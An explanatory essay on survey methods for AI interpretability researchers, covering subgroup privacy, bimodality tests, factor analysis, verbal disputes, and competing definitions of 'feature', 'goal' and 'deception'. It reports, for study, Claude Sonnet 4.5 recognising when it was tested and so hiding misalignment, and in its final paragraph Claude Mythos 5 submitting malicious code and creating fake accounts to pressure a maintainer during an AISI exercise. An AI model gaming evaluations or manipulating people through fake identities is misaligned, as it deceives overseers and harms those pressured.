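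Reporting results by subgroup can reveal individuals' answers. If 60 of 100 respondents agree with a statement, and 60 of 95 agree when one company is excluded, readers can work out that none of its five respondents agreed. Job title, gender and speciality together may also identify a single person. Organisers should therefore not publish results for groups of fewer than about ten, or any totals from which readers could calculate them. They should also use broad categories in any data they release, and ask permission before quoting comments, since colleagues may recognise who wrote a comment from its argument.

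Employees may still worry about contradicting their employer. A researcher whose company advertises its interpretability tools might not want to say that a deceptive model could easily fool those tools, and might skip the question or choose the middle answer. The results would then understate disagreement with employers, and weighting by employer wouldn't correct this. It would help if a university with no ties to the companies collected the answers and stored names separately. Asking about a hypothetical model instead of a real product should also make people more comfortable answering.

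For the most sensitive questions, respondents can toss a coin in private, tick "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can then tell whether a particular "yes" is sincere, but the organisers can still estimate the share of people whose true answer is "yes". Among 200 people, about 100 should get heads. If 130 tick "yes", about 30 of the other 100 must have answered "yes" truthfully, so the true share is around 30%. But the margin of error is about 13 points, compared with 6 if the question were asked directly, which is a large loss of precision when only 200 people have answered.

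## How can real division be told from uncertainty, noise and different meanings?

Suppose that 140 researchers rate a statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These are four invented sets of answers:

| Answers | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All 140 choose 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 70 choose 1 and 70 choose 7 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 choose each of the seven answers | 4 | 2 |
| 70 choose 2 and 70 choose 6 | 4 | 2 |

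The mean is the same in all four cases. The standard deviation helps, but only the full counts can distinguish an even spread of opinion from a field split between 2 and 6.

### What the middle answer means

Even those counts don't show why someone chose 4. *Middle alternatives revisited* describes a 2008 British survey that tried to find out. Interviewers asked roughly 3,100 people what they thought of one of three fairly obscure subjects, which were the performance of the European Commission, nanotechnology and genetically modified food. Whenever someone chose a middle answer such as "neither agree nor disagree", the interviewer asked why. Most had no opinion, and only 13% to 25%, depending on the subject, said that they had one and that it was in the middle.

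In a second survey, only half of the respondents saw a "don't know" option on the answer card, but the middle answer was about equally popular in both halves.

Researchers know more about their own field than the public knows about nanotechnology, so fewer of them would choose the middle answer for lack of an opinion. But the British respondents who did this tended to claim more interest in the subject than those who openly said "don't know", perhaps because they felt they ought to have a view. An interpretability researcher might likewise feel that they ought to have a view about features. A survey could ask everyone who chooses 4 whether they hold a middle position, don't know, think it depends on something the question leaves out, or find the question unclear. That would have made the middle answers about "representation" in the brain much easier to interpret.

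### Looking for more than one peak

Statisticians often check for separate groups with the dip test, which Hartigan and Hartigan (1985) introduced in *The Dip Test of Unimodality*. It uses the curve *F*(*x*), the share of answers at or below each value *x*. If the answers have one peak, this curve gets steeper up to the peak and flatter after it. If they have two, the curve is steep, then flatter, then steep again. The test finds the single-peaked curve *G* that stays closest to *F*, and the "dip" is the largest gap that remains between them:

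*D* = min over *G* of ( max over *x* of |*F*(*x*) − *G*(*x*)| )

When half the answers are 1 and half are 7, *F* jumps to 50% at 1, stays flat, and jumps to 100% at 7. Every single-peaked curve differs from *F* by at least 25 percentage points somewhere, so the dip is 0.25, the largest possible value. To judge a smaller dip, researchers use a computer to draw many samples of the same size from a distribution in which every value is equally likely. If fewer than 5% of those samples have a dip at least that large, they usually conclude that the answers have more than one peak.

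The number of respondents needed to detect two groups depends on how far apart the groups are. In simulations in *Z-Dip* (Di Martino, Cinelli and Cerqueti, 2025), 20 to 50 answers were nearly always enough, but the groups' centres were 8 to 12 within-group standard deviations apart, much further than opinions usually are. *Assessing bimodality to detect the presence of a dual cognitive process* (Freeman and Dale, 2012) tried more realistic distances with 250 to 2,000 answers. The test never detected two groups when there was only one, but it missed about 40% of the cases with two groups. To be detected, groups of equal size had to be about 3 standard deviations apart, and a minority of 10% had to be about 5 from the majority.

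Larger samples help only up to a point. In *Analyzing the fine structure of distributions*, even with 31,000 data points, the test could separate two groups only if they were at least about 2.4 standard deviations apart. Two equal bell-shaped groups less than 2 standard deviations apart merge into a single peak, so looking for separate peaks won't reveal them at any sample size.

If answers within each camp have a standard deviation of 1, equal camps centred on 2.5 and 5.5 would be just far enough apart for the test to detect. A dissenting tenth of the field would have to be five points away from everyone else, which is almost the whole scale. The test will therefore usually miss a small school of thought, so a negative result doesn't show that a field is united.

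The test can also report several peaks where there are none, because it assumes a continuous scale. On a seven-point scale, *F* rises in steps. If 20 people choose each answer, every step is about 14 percentage points high, and even the best single-peaked curve misses by about 7 points. With 140 answers on a continuous scale, a dip of about 4 points would count as evidence of several peaks, so the test would report several peaks in a perfectly even spread. Organisers can avoid this by comparing the dip with dips from simulated seven-point answers. The two peaks in the memory survey are less open to this objection, because respondents gave percentages.

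### Patterns across several questions

Camps are easier to recognise when people who disagree about one statement also disagree, in a predictable way, about others. In this invented example, six researchers rate four statements from 1 to 7:

| Statement | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models contain features whether or not anyone finds them | 7 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Every model has one correct list of features | 6 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
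| A thermostat has a goal | 7 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| A model can have a goal without representing it | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Factor analysis looks for a few underlying dimensions that would explain which answers go together. It starts from the correlations between statements. Here the two statements about features have a correlation of 0.94 and the two about goals have one of 0.92, but no feature statement has a correlation beyond ±0.1 with a goal statement. The analysis then treats each answer, after putting all the statements on a common scale, as

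answer = *a* × (position on dimension 1) + *b* × (position on dimension 2) + remainder

Each researcher has a position on each dimension, and each statement has its own *a* and *b*, known as loadings. The analysis chooses loadings that reproduce the correlations as closely as possible. Both feature statements get a loading of about 0.97 on one dimension and almost 0 on the other, because 0.97 × 0.97 is about 0.94. The loadings are reversed for the goal statements. In this table, knowing what someone thinks about features doesn't help predict what they think about goals, so it would be wrong to describe the researchers as two camps that disagree about both.

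Clustering sorts people instead of statements. In *k*-means, a common method, the analyst chooses the number of groups and the program picks a starting centre for each. The program assigns everyone to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members' answers, and repeats both steps until nobody changes group. With two groups, the best division of this table puts A, B and C in one and D, E and F in the other. This division reflects a real gap, since nobody rated either feature statement between 3 and 5.

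The program would produce two groups even if there were no gap in the answers. On the goal statements alone, the answers are spread fairly evenly from 1 to 7. The program would put B and E, who answered 4 both times, with either A and D or C and F, depending on the starting centres. A report of "two schools of thought about goals" would present a gradual difference as a division.

Letting software choose the number of groups isn't reliable. Freeman and Dale also tried a standard method that compares a one-group model with a two-group model and penalises the second for its extra complexity. It chose two groups in 81% of the simulations that contained only one. Lopsided data, which are common in surveys, can cause this error because a second group helps the model fit a long tail.

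Before clustering, analysts can reduce the data to a single dimension and test whether it has more than one peak, as *Sparse clusterability* describes. They can also check whether the groups they find in one random half of the respondents reappear in the other half. Some people tend to agree with whatever they read, which can make unrelated statements correlate and appear to form a dimension, so it helps to word some statements in the opposite direction. Six people are far too few for a real analysis, because two unrelated statements would have a correlation beyond ±0.8 about one time in 20. With 100 people, the corresponding figure is ±0.2.

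### Noise and different uses of the scale

Some of the spread in any set of answers is noise. The same person might answer 3 on Monday and 5 on Friday without having changed their mind. To measure this, organisers can ask some respondents the same question again about two weeks later. A much shorter gap would let people remember their first answer, and a much longer one would give them time to change their minds, especially in a field that moves as fast as AI.

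If the noise is independent each time, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the change between the two answers is twice the variance of the noise. Suppose the answers have a standard deviation of 2, so their variance is 4, and the changes have a variance of 3.2. Noise then accounts for 1.6 of the 4, and lasting differences between people account for the other 2.4. If the changes had a variance of 8, noise would account for the entire spread of answers, and there would be no stable disagreement in them.

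People who share an opinion can also use the scale differently, since some avoid strong answers and others like them. Having everyone rate the same few vignettes can correct for this. For example, suppose researchers rate how well a concept applies to three examples, ordered from weak to strong, and then to the case of interest. One researcher gives the examples 2, 4 and 6, and the main case 5. Another gives them 1, 2 and 4, and the main case 3. Their ratings of the main case fall on opposite sides of the midpoint, but both place it between the second and third examples.

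This correction assumes that everyone understands the examples the same way, which is doubtful for a disputed concept. The order of the ratings provides a check. If researchers rank the three examples differently, they probably aren't just using the numbers differently, and may be applying different concepts.

### Testing for a verbal dispute

*Verbal Disputes*, by David Chalmers, who also helped run the PhilPapers surveys, describes a method for identifying disputes about words. The basic idea is to stop using the disputed word and see whether the two sides can still find something to disagree about. A survey can do something similar by defining its terms.

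As an illustration, suppose that 300 researchers read about a team that has found a mechanism inside a model. The mechanism correctly predicts the model's answers to 80% of addition problems. The researchers then say whether they agree that "the team has explained how the model adds". Chance decides which of three versions they see:

| Definition of "explained" | Agree | Chance that two random respondents disagree |
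|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 100 | 50% |
| Predicted most of the model's answers | 92 of 100 | 15% |
| Accounted for every step of the computation | 6 of 100 | 11% |

The last column is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who agree. Most of the disagreement disappears once everyone has the same definition, which suggests that it came largely from different meanings. If the group had still split about 50 to 50 under each definition, the disagreement would have been about something other than these two meanings.

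The shrinkage isn't conclusive, however, because these definitions almost determine the answer. They would produce agreement even if nobody in the first group had been thinking of either. The organisers should therefore ask the first group what they meant by "explained". If nearly everyone who agreed had prediction in mind, and nearly everyone who disagreed wanted a complete account, that would be much stronger evidence that the dispute is verbal. Some people may choose whichever definition justifies the answer they have just given, so half of the group could choose a definition before reading about the team.

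A supplied definition can also fail because it contains another disputed word, as when the survey on AI consciousness explained "subjective experience" partly by using the word "experience". People who accept that they meant different things by a word may still disagree about which standard the field should adopt. A question that avoids the word can reveal this, such as whether the team's account is good enough to rely on when the model adds numbers it hasn't seen before. If the researchers are still divided, they really disagree about what the evidence supports or how much evidence is enough.

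### How many disagreements are about definitions?

Koçak and colleagues looked for definitional disagreements in nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, without surveying the guests. Two language models independently broke down each guest's arguments about AI into conclusions and premises, and a third compared their work and produced a final version. The models labelled each premise as a current fact, a forecast, a belief about causes, a value judgement or a definition.

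The models then paired optimistic conclusions about existential risk with pessimistic ones from other speakers. They judged that one person could not hold both conclusions in 7,526 of 9,182 pairs (82%). For these pairs, the models looked for the premises that clashed and classified each clash by type. They also identified "root" clashes, which would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable, but one of their root clashes is over a forecast of whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up.

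About 3% of the disagreements over existential risk were about definitions. Among the root disagreements, 4% were about definitions, 40% about beliefs about causes, and 26% about forecasts. If these figures applied to interpretability researchers, surveys would have little reason to spend so much effort on definitions.

They probably don't apply, partly because what people disagree about depends on the topic. Whether AI will cause human extinction is itself a forecast, so people naturally disagree about forecasts and causes. Whether a model has a goal depends much more directly on what counts as a goal. In the podcast debate about AI companions, disagreements about definitions rose to 8% of all clashes and 10% of the roots, but that debate was small and the increase could be due to chance.

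The classification is also uncertain. When two models found the same clash, they agreed on its type about 85% of the time, so a modest number of errors could greatly change a category as small as 3%. Two doctoral students checked 200 extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, but they did not check how the models classified the clashes.

The method's biggest problem is that it counts a clash only when two speakers make incompatible claims about the same proposition. In a purely verbal dispute, such as the invented one about the maze and the useless key, the speakers are talking about different propositions, so their premises don't conflict. The method could miss such a dispute or classify it as a disagreement about the facts. In the debate about AI companions, only 26% of the opposing pairs had conclusions that contradicted each other, which Koçak and colleagues take as a sign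 that the two sides were often making claims about different things. The 3% is therefore better evidence of how often podcast guests openly clash over definitions than of how often they unknowingly use the same word differently.

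## What is a learned feature, and how could researchers be asked?

Interpretability researchers may misunderstand one another because they use "feature" to mean different things, a kind of misunderstanding that the podcast study could not detect. No published survey seems to have asked them what they mean by the word, so the best evidence is their papers, many of which define it in only a sentence or two.

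### Definitions in the literature

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, often thousands long, called the layer's activity. Researchers picture each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction in that space is a particular mixture of the numbers. For example, a model's activity might point along a certain direction whenever a text is about coffee.

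*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) defines features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be separated into simpler factors, and compares them to the cells of an organism. Researchers who think this way often describe features as the basic parts of the algorithm the network has learned. On this view, those parts already exist in the network, and researchers have to discover them.

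*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) instead defines a feature as a property of the input that people can understand and that the model encodes in its activity. Given the word "dog", a model might encode "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Researchers often add that changing the encoded property should change the model's behaviour in a sensible way, and Barez and colleagues include this test in their definition.

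Others define a feature by its form. In *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025), a feature corresponds to a direction in a layer's activity. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* counts any direction or larger subspace as a feature, leaving experiments to show whether the feature means anything. Many researchers use the word for a unit of an SAE.

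Theorists often have no need to say what a feature is. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, describe a standard model in which a layer's activity *h* is

*h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + *f*₂*w*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*w*ₙ

Here each *f* is how strongly a feature is present and each *w* is that feature's direction. The theorist chooses the features at the start and asks how many of them a layer can hold. To apply the model to a real network, a researcher first has to guess what the network's features are.

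A more distant meaning comes from deep learning theory, where features describe how a network's output responds to tiny changes in its internal settings. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) contrasts this precise definition with the informal ones used in interpretability. The theoretical definition is mathematically clean but is little help in understanding what a network has learned.

"Feature" can mean a pattern in the input or the direction that encodes it, but this confusion is easy to fix. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) calls the pattern a "feature" and the direction a "feature vector". It is harder to agree on whether people must be able to understand a feature. The practical review requires this, while *Causality is Key* does not. Barez and colleagues tie features to "concepts", which they say may have no natural human description, but they also write that a feature corresponds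 to a "human-interpretable" concept.

### Two, four or twenty features

Suppose a network sorts 20 pictures into blue eggs, blue cubes, red eggs and red cubes. The first layer detects the object's colour and shape, and the next combines them to name the object. The number of features in the first layer depends on how "feature" is defined.

The obvious answer is that the network has two features, since it computes with colour and shape. But one could also say it has four, one for each kind of object, or even 20, one for each picture. All three descriptions can account for the network's answers on these pictures.

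An SAE may well learn four units, one for each kind of object. The four kinds can be drawn as the corners of a square, with colour along one axis and shape along the other, each equal to +1 or −1. Describing a red cube by its colour and shape takes activity of size 1 on each axis, or 2 in total. A single direction pointing at the red-cube corner needs only √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4. SAE training commonly penalises total activity, so it tends to favour the four units, even though the network itself worked with colour and shape. If the pictures also differ slightly in texture, a wide enough SAE could reproduce every picture exactly by giving each one its own unit.

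| Meaning of "feature" | Features in the layer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Basic unit of the network's computation | 2 | The next layer uses colour and shape |
| Property that researchers can manipulate | 2, or 6 with combinations | "Is a red cube" is also a property |
| Direction in the layer's activity | No fixed number | Two directions are enough to describe the square, but it contains endlessly many |
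| Unit of an SAE | 2, 4 or 20 | The count depends on the SAE's size and penalty |
| Something the theory assumes | Whatever the theorist chose | The list of features comes first |

The choice between two features and four has practical consequences. A network that works out colour separately should still register red when shown a red pyramid, but the four-object description has no place for a pyramid. Anyone predicting how the network handles new objects therefore needs to know about colour and shape. The four groups may be more useful for testing it on familiar objects, because if the network treats all red cubes alike, checking a few of them is enough. When a model has memorised something, such as celebrities' birthdays, even one feature per example can be the right description.

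Something similar seems to happen in real models. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers took an SAE with 49,152 units, trained on GPT-2, and trained a second, smaller SAE on the directions of those units. Using about four of its units at a time, the smaller SAE could account for 55% of the variation among those directions. Many of the original units may therefore be combinations, like "red cube". But the researchers examined only the SAE's directions, not what GPT-2 does with them, so the experiment can't show whether GPT-2 uses the combinations or their parts.

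### The coffee feature and the coffins

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* shows how the definitions lead to different conclusions about one result. It replicates Anthropic's use of SAEs to find understandable features in one of its models and steer the model with them. The replication used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and public SAEs with about 32,000 units for each of the model's 32 layers. Another AI model had labelled each unit from texts that activated it.

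Some units behaved as Anthropic's work would suggest. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responded to texts about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita.

A different unit, in layer 29, had the label "references to coffee" but also responded to "coffin". It seems to detect the letters "coff". When the researchers reduced its activity and gave the model a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model used words such as "casket" instead of "coffin".

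If a feature is any unit of an SAE, this one is a feature with a bad label. It is also a feature if we define features as properties of the input, but the property is a spelling rather than a drink. We don't know whether it is a basic unit of the model's computation, but it might be, because layer 29 is close to the output, where the model has to choose the next piece of a word. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* concludes that such units undermine claims to have extracted interpretable features, because the aim was to find human concepts rather than strings of characters. That is a fair criticism of the aim, but it doesn't show that the unit is an artefact of the SAE.

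Another unit, labelled as being about drinks, "particularly wine and coffee", responded to "cup of poison" but not to "coffee" on its own. Layer 18 had five coffee units with different labels, and the researchers could not tell them apart by testing words chosen to suit each label. They picked their examples by hand from one collection of SAEs, so the results show that labels can mislead but not how often.

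### Is there a correct list?

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask how best to carve a network "at its joints", which suggests that it has joints. But they also describe the nature of features as one of the field's most significant open questions, with no satisfying formal definition. They list several related questions as unsettled:

- Do networks really store more features than they have dimensions, by letting the directions overlap, or is this just a useful way to think about them?
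- When a larger SAE splits one unit into several, has something gone wrong?
- Does it matter how features are arranged relative to one another, which a plain list leaves out?

SAEs can't settle these questions by themselves, partly because their units depend on researchers' choices. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites a finding that SAEs trained on general text lacked good units for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat conversations had them.

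Tests with known answers also give mixed results, so saying that an SAE found a feature can mean very different things. In one test that Shi and colleagues describe, researchers trained SAEs on models that had learned chess from records of games. The best SAEs scored 0.48 out of 1 for finding facts about the board, while small classifiers trained to look for each fact scored 0.98, so the SAEs had not isolated much of the information in the models. In another test, researchers generated artificial data from 3,200 known directions. Two common types of SAE accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the data but closely matched only three of the directions. Another type recovered 99.9% of the 3,200.

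*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (2025) argues that researchers should insist on features that reappear when they retrain an SAE. If the features change from run to run, any explanation that uses them becomes suspect. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide up a network. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Similarly, a large SAE and a small one might describe the same model in more or less detail.

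This is a good answer to worries about splitting, but a weaker one to the results of Paulo and Belrose. Their SAEs differed only in their random starting points, which is hard to see as a difference in level of detail. The problem may not be universal, though. Shi and colleagues report an experiment in which 94% of the units in one SAE had a close counterpart in another with a different random start, compared with Paulo and Belrose's 30%. The share probably depends on the model, the SAE's size and how close a match must be to count.

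### Does the definition matter if the method works?

Some researchers would rather judge methods by what they can do. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explains why Google DeepMind's interpretability team stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by "proxy tasks", measurable problems on today's models that stand in for problems expected with future ones.

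The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and measured progress mainly by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt a model's activity with few active units. It now thinks it learned little from this measure about whether SAEs were useful, and it learned more from practical tests. For example, it had expected detectors built from SAE units to handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary detectors, but they mostly did not. The team therefore gave SAEs a lower priority, although it still considers them good at finding things nobody thought to look for.

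Google DeepMind's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it was good at recognising when it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers found a direction related to this awareness by comparing the model's activity on a single pair of prompts. When they subtracted it, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time, and SAEs did no better than this simple method. Google DeepMind does not discuss how to define a feature here, and didn't need to, because the direction was useful whether or not it was a basic unit.

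But the question still matters despite practical success. Someone who tested the "coff" unit only on sentences about drinks would have found that it worked well, and would have learned only later that it also responds to "coffin". Anyone who hopes to list all of a model's features, to check that it would never lie, needs to know what would make the list complete.

### What counts as "mechanistic"?

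DeepMind's team also says that its new work isn't really mechanistic interpretability, and adds that "semantics are unimportant here". That is reasonable for a team choosing its projects, but a survey has to decide whom to invite. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, find four uses of the word:

- In the narrow technical sense, the research must identify causes inside the model that help produce its output.
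- In the broad technical sense, any study of a model's internals qualifies.
- In the narrow cultural sense, the work must come from a particular community, which grew up partly around concerns about AI safety.
- In the broad cultural sense, the term covers all interpretability research.

Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image models, to distinguish his approach from the popular method of highlighting the pixels that most affect a model's answer. The community around him then moved to language models, where other researchers were already studying model internals. Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that the newcomers often reinvented existing methods, and that some of the established researchers later adopted the label because it attracted money and attention. Both come from interpretability research on language, so they describe the divide from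 one side. Sharkey and colleagues cite their paper but use the term in a technical sense, for research on the mechanisms that let a network generalise.

A survey could test whether the cultural meaning of "mechanistic" affects people's judgments. For example, everyone could read about the same study, in which researchers predict a sentence's grammar from a model's activity without changing anything inside the model. Half would read that it came from an AI safety group, and half that it came from a computational linguistics department. If the first half called the study mechanistic more often, the label would depend partly on who did the work. That would be another reason to invite people based on their work rather than this label, especially if the two communities also define "feature" differently.

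### Seven vignettes about one direction

The vignettes in this section are illustrations and do not come from any published survey. They borrow the approach of the neuroscience study of "representation", but supply more of the information that its respondents may have lacked. The first describes a direction, D, that passes every test:

> Direction D, in a middle layer of a language model, is active whenever a text is about coffee, in any language, and at no other time. When researchers increase it, the model writes about coffee. Later layers rely on it when the model answers ordinary questions about coffee. Five SAEs trained from different random starting points each have a unit for it, and a method that does not use SAEs finds it too. Nobody has managed to split it into simpler parts.

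Five of the others each change one part of this description:

- **Unselective:** D is also active for texts about court rulings and texts about tides.
- **No effect on output:** When researchers change D, other parts of the model compensate, and its answers stay the same.
- **Unused:** Later layers normally ignore D. The model writes about coffee only when researchers push D far beyond its usual range.
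- **One SAE:** Only one of the five SAEs has a unit for D, and the other method misses it.
- **No SAE:** None of the SAEs has a unit for D. Researchers found it by comparing the model's activity on texts about coffee and on other texts.

In the last vignette, researchers picked D at random. It has no consistent effect, later layers ignore it, and no method singles it out.

As in the "unused" case, a model can contain information that it hardly relies on. *Causality is Key* cites work on BERT, an older language model, in which a simple classifier could identify words' parts of speech from the model's activity with over 97% accuracy. When researchers removed the information that such classifiers use, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

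The random direction is included because people easily see meaning in one. In another BERT experiment that Shi and colleagues describe, people looked at the sentences that most strongly activated a direction. They found a pattern for 82% of random directions and 80% of the model's own coordinates, but for only 14% of random sets of sentences.

Respondents would read the vignettes in random order and say whether D is a feature of the model. They could also answer "it depends on something the description leaves out", "I don't know" or "the question is unclear". Four of the definitions predict different sets of answers:

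| Vignette | Basic unit of computation | Property one can manipulate | Any direction | Unit of an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every test | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unselective | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No effect on output | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unused | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One SAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No SAE | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Random | No | No | Yes | No |

The theorist's meaning predicts no particular answers, because under it the list of features is given in advance. No column has a "no" for the direction that only one SAE finds, so a respondent who says it isn't a feature probably thinks features have to be reproducible. A good follow-up would be to ask separately whether the "coff" unit is a feature and whether it is a feature *for coffee*.

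### Interpreting the answers

Seven yes-or-no answers can form 128 patterns, so someone answering at random would match one of the four columns about 3% of the time. If most respondents match a column, they are probably applying definitions.

Suppose 45 of 120 respondents follow the "basic unit" column and another 45 follow the "property" column. These two groups use the word "feature" differently, but they don't disagree about D, since the vignettes give them all the relevant facts. To find out whether they also disagree about real networks, the survey needs a question that avoids the word and leaves the facts open, such as whether two teams with perfect tools and no contact would divide the same model into the same parts. If about 30 people in each group say yes, the dispute over "feature" is largely verbal. If 40 say yes in the first group and only 10 in the second, the groups have different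 expectations about networks, and experiments on whether different SAEs give matching results could help settle the disagreement.

To check for confusion, the survey could repeat one vignette later for some respondents, with tennis in place of coffee and everything else the same. If many of them changed their answers, they would not be applying a stable definition. But if most people kept choosing "it depends", the vignettes might be at fault, and the survey should include a question about what was missing.

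Respondents might also accept every vignette except the random one. That pattern matches none of the columns, but it needn't reflect confusion, since these respondents may think that a feature has to pass most of the tests and that no single test is essential. Vignettes in which D fails two or three tests at once would show how many failures they accept.

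## When does a model have goals or deceive, and how could researchers be asked?

AI researchers use "goal" in at least four senses and "deception" in at least three. On the standard philosophical definition, a model can't deceive anyone unless it is aiming at something, so researchers who disagree about goals may also disagree about deception, even when they have read the same transcripts.

### Four accounts of having a goal

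On the predictive account, a system has a goal if assuming it has one is a good way to predict what it does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett popularized this idea, and Matt MacDermott and colleagues turned it into a measurement in 2024. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) give the example of a mouse in a maze, which has the goal of reaching the cheese to the extent that assuming this goal predicts its turns.

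Suppose that every junction offers two ways to go, and the mouse takes the one towards the cheese 90% of the time. A simple score compares a forecaster who expects this with one who expects random turns:

0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53

A mouse that turned at random would score 0, and one that always turned towards the cheese would score 1.

A low score needn't mean the mouse has no goal. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a maze with no cheese. No turn brings the mouse closer to cheese, so a hungry mouse that searches everywhere scores the same as one that isn't interested. A mouse may also want the cheese but be bad at mazes. Tom Everitt and colleagues try to allow for this by first measuring what a system can do, then measuring how fully it uses those abilities for the task.

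Supporters of the predictive account can cite another result from the experiment with the useless key. Arghal and colleagues also built mazes with two equally short routes to the target, one with a key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, whereas a model that ignored keys would presumably have taken that route about half the time. Attributing a preference for keys to the model therefore improves predictions of its behavior, even though the keys did nothing.

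The internal-state account also requires something inside the system to represent an outcome and steer the system's actions towards it. In Sen Sharma and colleagues' experiment with attention heads, copying an internal state often made a model carry out the same step in another program, which is the kind of evidence supporters of this account want. Arghal and colleagues offer weaker evidence. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to read the maze model's internal activity, and recovered a rough map that included the target, as well as plans several steps long. The model's moves broadly fitted the map, but representing where the target is doesn't amount to having the goal of getting there. Williams and colleagues similarly distinguish believing that a house is on fire from intending to set it on fire, and say that few researchers have studied how such differences show up inside AI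 systems.

Both accounts have trouble specifying the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just something to eat. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because the result depends on how researchers describe the agent and its possible goals. That seems too strong, since once researchers have specified several candidate goals, which one best predicts the mouse's turns is a matter of fact. A survey question still has to name the goal precisely.

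On the stable-disposition account, a goal must persist across settings. CaML's pollsters used this idea to contrast role-playing with goals that persist across contexts. Supporters can cite a 2025 result by Everitt and colleagues, who found that goal-directedness in language models differs from performance and generalises across tasks. It is less clear how many settings are enough. A chess player aims at checkmate only during a game, but most people would still call that a goal.

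On the role-play account, the goal belongs to a character that the model is playing. The AI researcher Murray Shanahan is probably its best-known proponent. Smith and colleagues' example of the guard fits this account well, since Gemini 2.5 Pro answered as if it were writing fiction. Moderate supporters think that only some behaviour is role-play, and would check whether the behaviour disappears when the prompt no longer suggests the character. Researchers looking for a stable disposition would run the same test, so the two camps may have little to disagree about. Strict supporters think that a language model is always playing a character, so the model itself never has a goal, however stable its behaviour, and more behavioural tests wouldn't change their minds. Their dispute with everyone else is probably about what "the model" refers to.

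### Three definitions of deception

Williams and colleagues give the standard definition of deception as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief. The 2026 poll item on "deceptive AIs" used much the same idea. This intent definition covers deception without false statements, as when a footballer fools a defender with a feint or a salesman misleads a customer by leaving something out. The deceiver must have a goal, and presumably something like a belief, since it is hard to try to make people believe a falsehood without some idea of what is true.

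Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues published a formal version in 2023 that can be applied without looking inside the model. Roughly, a model intends an effect if it would have acted differently had the effect been guaranteed anyway. It believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true. Someone who holds the predictive account of goals could therefore accept the intent definition and still judge a model by its behaviour.

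On the lying definition, a model deceives if it asserts something that it represents as false. This requires a belief-like state and the ability to make assertions, but not a goal of misleading anybody. Honest mistakes, jokes and fiction don't count. Williams and colleagues instead define lying as asserting something that one does not believe to be true. The definitions give different results if a model makes up a reference and has no belief about whether it exists. The model is then lying under Williams and colleagues' definition, but not under the first one, because it doesn't represent its claim as false.

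The effects definition ignores inner states. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Christian Tarsney for an approach of this kind, under which a model deceives if it persistently gives misleading answers that users will predictably misinterpret. They object that anyone who hopes to detect deception from a model's internals assumes that inner states matter. That gives interpretability researchers a good reason to want a richer definition, though a regulator who mainly wants to protect users might be content with this one.

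| Definition | Needs a goal? | Needs a belief-like state? | On the strict role-play account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Yes | Probably | Only the character can deceive |
| Lying | No | Yes | Only the character can lie |
| Effects | No | No | The model can deceive |

Researchers also disagree about whether models have beliefs. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell reported that probes could predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, and titled their paper "The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann replied that such probes generalised poorly, and that a state isn't a belief unless the model uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and altered the states to check that they affected the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein have since proposed four requirements for belief that a state can meet to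 varying degrees. Anyone who agrees with them will struggle to answer yes or no when asked whether a model is lying, so a survey should let respondents answer "partly".

### The model with the fake accounts

In July 2026, during a hacking exercise at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code. The maintainer refused, AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, and Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

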